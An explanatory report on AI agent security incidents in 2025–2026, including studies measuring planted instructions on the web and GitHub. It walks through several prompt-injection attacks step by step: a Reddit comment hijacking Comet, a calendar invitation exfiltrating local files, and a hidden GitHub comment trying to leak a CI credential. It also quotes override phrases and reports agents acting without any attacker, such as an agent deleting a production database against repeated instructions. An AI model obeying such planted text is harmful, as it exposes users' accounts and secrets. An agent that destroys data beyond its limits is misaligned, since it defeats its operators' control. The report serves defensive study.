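# Security incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and early 2026: browsing, code execution and file access

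## What an AI agent does, and what counts as an incident

An AI agent is software in which a large language model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It opens web pages, runs commands, and reads or changes files for the person who set the task. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which run on a programmer's own computer, are among the most widely used. Others work inside a browser or an office suite, where they handle mail and documents.

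A series of security incidents involving such agents became public during 2025 and early 2026. In some, an agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page or an email. In others, an agent wiped a database or a home directory without being attacked. Some users also had their agents break into other people's systems. People call all of these "incidents", and they use the same word for laboratory demonstrations in which nobody lost anything. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an agent works.

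### The agent loop

CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) Engineers often call the scaffolding the harness. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or visit a page itself. The harness does that when the model's text contains a request for it.

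Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The harness then builds the prompt, which is the full text it sends to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request.

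The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to do something. In this case, the call is for a shell command that prints the contents of README.md. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output, here the text of the README, to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model may then output another tool call to edit the file, and the harness runs that too. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the user, for instance that the diagram is in place. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

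So the contents of the README, whoever wrote it, end up in the same prompt as the user's request, and most attacks on agents exploit this.

The example also shows that the limits on an agent may not cover all of its tools. Codex has a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. These servers are programs that offer an agent extra tools or data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

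### What browsing, commands and files each put at risk

When an agent reads a web page, text written by a stranger enters its prompt, even though nothing on the user's machine changes. Emails, calendar invitations and bug reports can also bring in text from strangers.

An AI agent's commands take effect on the systems it can access. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test in which staff gave an agent a command line on a stand-in for the user's computer and tried to trick it into downloading and running a program from an untrusted address. An attacker who manages this can run any code on that computer and use it to start an ordinary intrusion. The staff also tried to make agents send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient and write a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. They often succeeded in all three. The model was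 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the possible consequences are the same for any agent with those tools.

An AI agent with file access can read or destroy private data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a working attack. Where the reports made the operation clear, 44% concerned overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets, and in 42% of the cases the agent reached outside the project folder it was supposed to work in. Most of the reports are complaints that users filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, so the percentages may not reflect what agents most often do, and may undercount leaks that users didn't notice.

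The three risks are worse in combination. An agent that reads strangers' text but has no access to private data has little to leak. If it can also read the user's files and send data out, a stranger's text may be enough to make it send those files to someone else. Shell access makes this combination hard to avoid, because one command can read a file and another can post it to a server.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

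Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the text overrides the instructions the model is supposed to follow. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who might type a message into a chatbot to get around its content rules or to make it reveal the developer's hidden instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Without accessing the system directly, the attacker puts instructions in something the model is likely to retrieve later, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions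 and approve him for interview. If the model complies, the recruiter interviews him without knowing why the model approved him.

In the README example, an indirect injection would be a sentence in the file, and it would reach the model in the output of a tool call that the user had good reason to want. Some cases mix direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues mention text that a user copies from an attacker's website and pastes into the chat. CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" when planted text leads an agent to take harmful actions rather than just give a wrong answer.

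### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

Computer security has good answers to this problem in other settings. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, for example, a name. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the name separately from the command, so the database never runs it as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws a parallel with computer memory, where outside data cannot become code if the processor does not execute any region of memory that a program can write to.

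A language model has no such second channel. As David C explains, it only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the stranger's web page. Harnesses do label the parts of that text. Codex gives each message one of four roles, which Bolin lists in falling order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Models also learn to use a tool's output without obeying instructions in it. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) stresses that this ranking is a goal of training and that the architecture does not guarantee it.

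In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role labels affect how models internally represent text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. With correct labels, the classifier gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. The figure was 83% without labels and 85% when the entire conversation was labeled as the user's words. The style of the passages determined the result, and the labels made almost no difference.

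Those figures come from one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, although Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. An attack might also work without role confusion, if a model correctly identifies a sentence as coming from a web page but obeys it anyway. Still, the measure predicts behavior rather well. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

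Models do not obey every instruction they read. In another of the tests by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands worked in at most 2% of tries against every model but one. Training a model to refuse known attacks is useful, but it is a weaker protection than a parameterized query because an attacker can keep looking for wording that the training did not cover. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully close the gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the question slightly more open, describing the separation of instructions from data as a research problem with the proviso "if attainable".

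### Whose privileges an agent uses

A coding agent on a personal computer normally runs with the privileges of the user who started it. Unless something restricts it, it can read the user's keys to other servers and delete the user's photographs. Within a company, an agent may have its own account, and that account's permissions then limit the damage it can do.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates this with an invented company that lets an agent handle procurement. For convenience, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted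 agent taking permitted actions, so nobody notices for some time. In a second example, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to clean up the firewall logs as well. He isn't authorized to delete those logs, but the agent's permissions allow it to, so it deletes them.

Security engineers have long called this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that acts for someone with low ones. Engineers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent's tools directly. He also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. That rule would leave an agent that reads mail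 from strangers with very few tools, which helps explain why vendors have been slow to adopt it.

### Grades of evidence

Standard definitions differ on what to count. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which harm occurred, while other schemes also count near misses. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines an attack as an attempt, so it includes failed attacks, which may not be incidents under the OECD's definition.

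*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates how a case came to light from whether it harmed a real party. The grades in this report adapt that scheme.

| Grade | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A product has a flaw that someone could exploit. It often has a CVE, a public identifier for that specific flaw. |
| Demonstration | Researchers made an attack work, and no outside party came to harm. |
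| Attack attempt | A real attacker acted, with or without success. |
| No-attacker failure | An agent did something harmful or unauthorized with no adversary's input behind it. |
| Realized harm | A real party suffered a documented consequence, such as lost data or stolen credentials. |

A case can earn more than one grade. An attack attempt also counts as realized harm if it ends with stolen passwords, but only as an attempt if a filter stops it. A demonstration against a live commercial product is still a demonstration, provided that the researchers harmed nobody else. Occasionally they do harm others. Kumar and colleagues list a research project in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part, and they count it as realized harm.

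The grade for failures without an attacker matches a category in CAISI's request for information, which covers the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The Australian guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to keep a server running and switches off security updates because they require a restart.

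An incident with no documented harm may still have caused harm, because the affected user may not know about it. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, the user never learned of the problem. Those cases typically involved the silent theft of credentials.

The AI system's role in an incident also matters. In most of the cases that follow, the agent itself made the consequential tool call. Kumar and colleagues include in this category a system that fetches a web address without a human choice in between. If an attacker uses a stolen password to copy an AI service's chat history, the AI system is the target and no agent has acted. If a chatbot recommends a malicious package and a programmer installs it, a person has acted on the chatbot's output. When criminals direct an agent against somebody else's network, the agent does what its user wants, so the attack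 needs no prompt injection, and the victim is a third party.

Two well-known cases illustrate the grades. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze and against repeated instructions. This counts as realized harm with no attacker. EchoLeak, from June 2025, was a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking anything in it. It counts as a demonstration because Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer.

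## Web pages that redirect browsing agents

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can summarize a page, buy something or sort out an inbox when the user asks. The agent opens pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, which is usually logged in to mail, shops and perhaps a bank. Comet, from the search company Perplexity, was one of the first AI browsers open to the public, and OpenAI released its own, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Security researchers soon got both to follow instructions from people other than the user.

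### From a Reddit comment to a stolen account

In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described an attack in which one Reddit comment let an attacker take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. Both worked for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing an agent for it when they examined Comet's.

The attacker controlled only a comment on a Reddit post. The comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarizing the page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. The model treated the instructions in the comment as part of that request.

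After the user pressed the button, the agent acted without further input from them. It opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read the email address there. It then started a new login with that address, which made Perplexity email the user a one-time code. The user was also logged in to Gmail, so the agent could open the inbox and read the code. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, allowing the attacker to log in to Perplexity as the user.

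The user's existing Perplexity session would have interfered with a new login, so the instructions sent the agent to Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end of the domain name. Browsers treat that as a different domain, where the user had no session.

This was a demonstration, and Chaikin and Sahib do not report any attacker using the flaw. Brave told Perplexity about it on July 25, and Perplexity had a fix two days later, but it was incomplete. By August 13 the attack seemed to have stopped working. Brave published its post a week later and then added that further testing had shown Comet still did not fully block attacks of this kind.

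### Why separating one site from another does not help

A browser often holds logins for dozens of sites and automatically attaches the right one when it contacts a site. Without a barrier, a script on any page could fetch the user's inbox and read it. Browsers prevent this with the same-origin policy, under which a script from one site cannot read what another site returns. (Two addresses have the same origin if their protocol, host name and port all match.) A site can make exceptions for other sites through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS).

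In Brave's attack, the agent opened Gmail as the user might have done, and the browser loaded the inbox because the user was logged in. The agent then copied the code from Gmail into a Reddit reply box. No script on Reddit requested anything from Gmail. The code passed between the sites through the model's prompt, which the same-origin policy does not cover. Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy and cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) "effectively useless" against this attack.

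The same-origin policy doesn't stop people from copying a code from their email and posting it on Reddit. It doesn't need to, because people rarely want to do that and a website would have to trick them into it. In an AI browser, a model makes that decision, and hidden text can influence it. A browser could confine its agent to one site per task, but then the agent couldn't compare prices between shops or add a booking to a calendar, and tasks like these are much of the reason to use an agent.

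Chaikin and Sahib suggest that the browser label page content as untrusted, check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for, and require the user's approval before anything sensitive, such as sending an email. They concede that labels are not enough, because any output from a model that has read an untrusted page may be unsafe. Their last suggestion, which depends less on the model, is to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and give an agent that only summarizes pages fewer powers. A user who wants a summary of a Reddit thread doesn't need an agent that can open mail.

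Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's further disclosures showed an industry-wide problem, and that OpenAI built several of Brave's recommendations into Atlas.

### Scams that work on people too

Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, tested Comet in the same month. Two of the three tests in Guardio's *Scamlexity* exposed the agent to the kinds of scam that criminals already use on people, with no prompt injection.

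Guardio had an AI website builder make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in the Comet browser and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch." In the worst case, the agent put the watch in the cart, filled in the stored address and card details, and completed the order without asking. In other runs, Comet refused because something looked suspicious, or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio does not say how many runs there were or how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows that Comet could give a card number to a fake shop, but not how likely that was.

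For the next test, they sent an email from a new ProtonMail account, posing as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page criminals had been running for several days. Google Safe Browsing, Comet's active blocklist, had not yet flagged the page. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank and opened the link. It then prompted the user to log in on the fake page and helped with the form. A user who had read the email might have noticed the sender's address, but Comet had read it for them.

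The third test did use hidden instructions. A message made to look as if it came from a doctor's office included a link to blood test results. The link led to a captcha, a checkbox meant to keep out automated visitors. At a captcha, the agent should stop and let the user take over. But invisible text on the page said this was a special captcha that AI assistants could solve for their users. The agent clicked it, and the browser downloaded a file. Guardio used a harmless file, but a criminal could have used malware.

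All three are demonstrations, and Guardio records no response from Perplexity. In the shop and bank email tests, the agent did not check who it was dealing with. This complicates the usual explanation that agents are vulnerable because they fail to separate instructions from data. Even a model that separated them perfectly could have bought the watch, because the user had told it to buy one. Guardio wants AI browsers to check links, senders and domain names as part of the agent's decisions. Guardio sells this sort of product, but its tests support the advice.

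### The injections against ChatGPT Atlas

On the day Atlas was announced, a security researcher put a line of barely legible grey text into a Google Docs document and asked Atlas to analyze the page, Futurism reported. The text was an instruction to answer "Trust No AI," and Atlas followed it instead of summarizing the document. The Register, a technology news site, got the same result in its own test. The attacker controlled a document, and the agent only printed the wrong words. This is the weakest kind of demonstration because no data left the browser, but it confirmed that text in a document could override the user's request.

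Other demonstrations relied on an action by the user. Fortune (2025) described a web page whose buttons secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard. If the agent clicked one, the user might later paste the link without noticing and end up on a phishing page.

*OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) describes a flaw that the security company NeuralTrust found in the address bar of OpenAI's Atlas browser, which accepts either a web address or a command to the agent. NeuralTrust wrote commands that looked like web addresses, and Atlas treated them as the user's own words, which it trusts more than text from a page. The attack only works if the user pastes the malformed link into the bar and submits it. SC Media noted that an attacker could use a "copy link" button, so that the user would not see the odd text at the end of the link until after pasting it. The attack is close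 to direct prompt injection, except that the user doesn't know what they are submitting.

The security company LayerX reported a different type of flaw, in which a malicious page could make the user's browser send a forged request to ChatGPT with the user's login attached. The request could write instructions into ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, and these would take effect when the user next asked ChatGPT for something. The same-origin policy does not prevent request forgery, an old web attack, because the policy mainly limits what a script can read, not what it can send. The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser, but LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default. LayerX acted responsibly in telling OpenAI and withholding the technical details, but outsiders cannot check the claim without them. The flaw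 is best graded as a vulnerability.

None of these reports identifies a victim. However, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), a page from the organization's incident monitor, classes the Atlas findings as an incident. For one news article, it describes the harm as "realized and ongoing" on the grounds that researchers had demonstrated the risks. That counts as a demonstration under the grades in the previous section, and it would not meet the OECD's own definition of an incident, which requires that harm occurred.

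OpenAI's first detailed response came from its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, the day after the launch. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and pointed to two controls. In logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's accounts, so a hijacked agent has much less to steal. Watch Mode requires the user to keep the tab in view while the agent works on a sensitive site, and pauses the agent if the user moves to something else. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, approved of logged-out mode but could not get Watch Mode to start. In his quick test on GitHub and an online bank, Atlas carried on after he switched to another application. He also objected more generally that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is still a failure, because an attacker with time will find the remaining 1%,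 and that logged-in mode leaves users to judge which sites are safe.

In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced a security update prompted by attacks found in OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act on reading it. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again several times before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. This was also a demonstration by the vendor against its own product. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against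 such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. It advises users to stay logged out where they can, to check confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad requests such as telling the agent to review their mail and do whatever is needed.

### A calendar invitation that reached local files

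*PerplexedBrowser*, which the security company Zenity published in March 2026, describes an attack that, unlike those above, read files stored on the user's own computer. A calendar invitation led Comet to open the files and send their contents to an attacker. Any browser can display local files if the user types a file path in the address bar, and Comet's agent could do the same when the user asked it to.

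The researchers set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The attacker controlled an invitation and a website. The invitation began with a plausible job interview, including names, an agenda and a time. Below a long run of blank lines, where few people would scroll, it contained text that imitated a button, followed by a reminder in the format Comet uses for its internal notes. The researchers knew this format because they had extracted Comet's system prompt. According to the hidden text, the normal button for accepting the meeting was broken, and the user had to accept by going to a website and following the steps there.

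When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent opened the website in the background, so the calendar stayed on the screen. The site's instructions were in Hebrew, which Zenity had found made Comet's safeguards easier to bypass, and they presented the rest of the task as a treasure hunt. The agent searched the computer's folders and opened a file where the researchers had put dummy credentials. It then added the contents to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and loaded that address, so the attacker could read them in the server's log. In one version Comet warned the user after the data had been sent, but in the background version it gave no warning.

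Zenity calls the attack "zero-click," although the user did have to ask Comet to accept the meeting. The user didn't have to open a suspicious link or approve any of the later steps. The text contained no explicit request for passwords. Each step appeared to be part of accepting the meeting, and the agent combined the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. Zenity calls this "intent collision."

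Perplexity received the report on October 22, 2025, and rated the flaw critical. On January 23, 2026, it issued a fix that barred the agent from opening local file addresses. Zenity got around it within four days by changing the address's prefix. Perplexity issued another patch on February 11, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. This is a better fix than more training because the block is in the browser's code, where no prompt can override it. But it protects only local files, so someone who hijacks the agent by another route may still reach any accounts the user is logged in to. Perplexity also made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation, which Zenity considers a useful but weaker safeguard.

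Zenity's attack was a demonstration using its own accounts and false credentials, but it shows how a real attacker could prepare. The researchers repeatedly tested their invitation on their own copy of Comet, adjusting it until it worked reliably with many different user requests. A criminal could do the same and send the victim only the finished version. OpenAI hopes to find such attacks before outsiders do. It argues that its attacking model has an advantage because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which the company does not show to users. In a later post, Guardio reported that an AI browser's network traffic revealed how the agent interpreted pages and decided what was safe to click. A browser that leaks this much reduces its vendor's advantage, and Guardio warned that scammers could use the information to tune their pages.

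### Planted text on live sites

Researchers have also found instructions for AI agents that other people had placed on ordinary websites. The most detailed report is Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026. Unit 42 is the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering, and it found the pages in its own monitoring data.

Unit 42's main case is a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text aimed at the AI systems that advertising platforms use to screen advertisements. The text told the model to approve the advertisement and claimed that a compliance team had already validated it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. Some used zero-size or white-on-white text, and others were placed far outside the visible area. One was encoded, and a script decoded it only after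 a delay, when a scanner might already have finished. The page's author repeated the command in several languages and labeled the attempts by number and technique in the code, much as a tester would.

Unit 42 observed the planted text but knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in actual use, although its heading describes the case as the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review. The case was therefore an attack attempt, and a fairly serious one, because the page was a working scam and its author had an obvious reason to want approval.

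The report lists twelve more cases.

| What the planted text asked for | Where it was on the page | Unit 42's severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend an imitation betting site as the official one | Visible, in the footer | High |
| Delete the database | Hidden by styling | Critical |
| Sign the user up for a paid plan | Inserted by a script | High |
| Erase the file system and overload the machine | Hidden by styling | Critical |
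| Donate through a payment link | In the page's metadata | High |
| Buy a pair of running shoes | Off screen | High |
| Send $5,000 to a PayPal account | Hidden by styling | High |
| Reveal a company's contact data | Visible, in the footer | Critical |
| Rate a job candidate "extremely qualified" | Transparent and off screen | Medium |
| Produce irrelevant output | Transparent, zero size | Low |
| Print "cabbage" five million times | Hidden by styling | Low |
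| Write only praise for a spa | Zero size, in the background color | Medium |

Unit 42 could see little of which injections succeeded, so it based its severity ratings on the action each one requested. An instruction to delete a database is therefore rated critical even if no agent followed it. Some of the people who wrote the injections may not have expected to do damage. The instruction to erase the file system appeared with a demand to stop data scraping, so it looks like a website owner's retaliation against bots that copy his pages. The cabbage request was on a blog post about accessibility settings.

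Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%, ahead of data destruction at 14.2% and bypassing content moderation at 9.5%. The methods were mostly crude. Plain visible text was the most common way to deliver the injected prompts, at 37.8%, and about three quarters of the pages contained only one. The ad-review page was far more elaborate than most of the others.

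Other searches have found planted instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) adds a test of whether models comply, and smaller models did so at rates of up to 8%. A search of web pages can't show whether an agent has obeyed the instructions, because the page looks the same either way. Confirming a hijack would require the agent's record of what it read and did, which the user or the company that runs the agent normally holds.

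## How often planted instructions occur, and whether models follow them

Unit 42's cases show that people plant instructions for AI agents on live websites, but not how common the practice is. Measuring that requires searching a body of text of known size and counting the planted instructions in it. In 2026, researchers published such searches of the web and GitHub. Some also gave the planted text to language models to see how often the models followed it.

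### Ten per million web addresses

Khodayari and three co-authors searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and got 27,860 matches. Many of these were in tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, often in groups that shared the same page structure, and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 matches, or about 10 per million addresses.

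Nakibly and Babo (2026) calculated another figure, 13 per million, in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* by dividing the web study's total of 15.3K finds by the 1.2 billion addresses. But the web team got 3,312 of those finds by searching for the same phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. These searches return only the servers that match, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate.

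The 12,075 instances of planted instructions were on only 285 hosts, because an operator who adds an instruction to a site's layout puts it on every page. Rates were lower on popular sites and highest among domains ranked between 100,000th and one millionth in popularity, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites would probably encounter planted instructions at a below-average rate.

Site operators had put about 81% of the detected instructions on their own pages. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job postings. Only 220, under 2%, were in users' comments and posts, the route Brave used in its attack on Comet.

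### What the text on web pages asks for

Khodayari's team sorted all 15,387 instances, including those from Censys and Shodan, by aim. An instance can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim of the planted text | Finds | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system that reads it | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
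| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Start the job application with a phrase that gives the bot away |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

The team classes disruption as offensive, but it was mainly aimed at software that collects web pages in bulk, often to train models. One text tells the model to return random numbers and declares that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property. Its author seems to be protesting against data collection and to have little interest in harming anyone's agent. Requests that could do serious damage were much rarer. The disruption row includes 157 destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and only 13 of the instructions in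 the whole collection were requests for secrets or a system prompt.

Just over half of the instructions found were in HTTP headers, which are lines that a server sends ahead of the page and a browser doesn't display. Most of these headers had invented names such as "X-AI". Other instructions were in comments in the page's code, in metadata, or in text the same color as the background. When the team reloaded the pages in January 2026, only 236 of the planted texts were visible on screen. An agent that works from a page's extracted text would not normally receive the headers, so many of these instructions may never reach a model.

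Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions found. Forcepoint noticed similar reuse across domains and, according to Help Net Security, took it as a sign of organized tooling. Khodayari's team saw no evidence of coordination in their data. Site owners who copy a line from elsewhere would produce the same pattern, so reuse alone is weak evidence of a campaign.

Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots, each with two to three billion pages, for planted instructions and published its results in April 2026. It first searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and finally reviewed the results manually. Much of what it found was harmless. Some authors asked visiting assistants to change their tone, and others asked them to include useful context in any summary of the page. Businesses asked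 assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several instructions to delete the files on a user's machine. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, who had not adopted the stronger methods that researchers published in 2025.

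The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as a sign of growing interest, but it gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. Two snapshots taken three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend.

### One GitHub issue, two documents

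On most public GitHub projects, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). Some projects have an agent read these first to label them, find duplicates or review the code. The agent often runs inside the project's continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that build, test and publish its software, and those jobs may hold credentials. Researchers have shown that text in an issue or pull request can make such agents reveal credentials.

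In July 2026, someone filed issue #28575 with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The project's maintainers would have seen an ordinary report that the program crashed on startup if the user's API key contained special characters.

The issue also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives in the raw text. The comment addressed the project's agent for finding duplicate issues and claimed that the agent was in a special maintenance mode. It told the agent to use its shell tool to copy the job's GitHub credential into a variable that later steps could read, and to encode the credential first so that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs would miss it. The variable's name looked like part of the agent's normal output. If any later step had printed the variable, outsiders could have read the credential.

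A maintainer who checked the issue on the website would have seen nothing wrong. The author had evidently prepared, because the comment named the agent's actual shell tool. Nakibly and Babo, who found the issue, do not report that the agent obeyed, so it counts as an attempted attack.

### From 142.7 million items to 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, analyzed 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Two thirds came from their own crawl of every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a partial public record, which extended the study back to August 2025 and added comments.

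Nakibly and Babo first searched for phrases, as in the web study. In one month of GitHub text, this gave 123 candidates after filtering, of which 116 were false positives. Some were ordinary English that happened to match, and many were discussions or tests of prompt injection. They then searched for hidden text, whatever its wording.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
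| With hidden text, after removing routine markers left by software | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model as possibly addressed to an AI agent | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text from projects' own templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand | 2,281 |
| Attacks among the confirmed items | 43 |

The template step removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects provide a form for new issues and pull requests, and the form may contain hidden notes. GitHub copies those notes into every submission, so each contributor appears to have hidden them.

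The manual review mattered even more for the attacks. The stronger model had labeled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had labeled as something else. Without the review, the count would have been more than twenty times too high, which is a reason to be wary of totals based only on a model's labels.

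### Most hidden text on GitHub is not hostile

Two thirds of the 2,281 confirmed items (1,519) were messages from projects to their own agents. In one project, several agents share a list of issues. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden comment, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim then works on the issue.

Another 374 items steered what an agent writes. Many set the language or tone of an AI reviewer, and 43 asked only for reviews in Japanese. A pull request to pandas-stubs, a Python programming library, contained a full work plan for the AI, with a heading that described the plan as invisible to human reviewers.

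Nakibly and Babo classify 345 items as defensive. Most of these told contributors' agents to identify themselves or to leave certain parts of a form to a human. A few were traps. One project asked any automated agent to add three robot emojis to the title of its pull request, so that the maintainers would know no person had written it.

The remaining 43 items, about 2%, were attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as hidden text meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. An instruction to skip an issue may be an attack if an outsider hides it, but a project that gives its own agent the same instruction is configuring it.

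In the complete crawl, the rate of hidden text for agents rose from 7.0 per million items in June to 15.4 in September. Harmless messages from projects to their own agents drove the increase. The crawl found 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

These messages may still create a weakness. Anyone who can comment can post text in the same format. Of the hidden markers, 47 recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. If the program that reads a marker doesn't check who posted it, an outsider could forge an approval. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether programs make this check, and they found no attack that copied a project's real markers.

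### Who the 43 attacks were aimed at

Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets from the agent's environment, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as by making it report that an issue had passed a check. The other 16 tried to use the agent for the attacker's benefit. Eleven of these were copies of one issue that a single account filed in its own repositories on one day in June. The account holder told any agent that took on the work to first follow the account and star its projects. These 11 count as attacks under the study's rules, but they are closer to spam than to credential theft.

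Some of the rest may be security research. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo still counted these because the same services can receive real secrets, and the victim can't tell the difference.

The 43 attacks among the 142.7 million items come to one in 3.3 million. But 19 of them were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, so this average greatly understates the exposure of those companies' projects.

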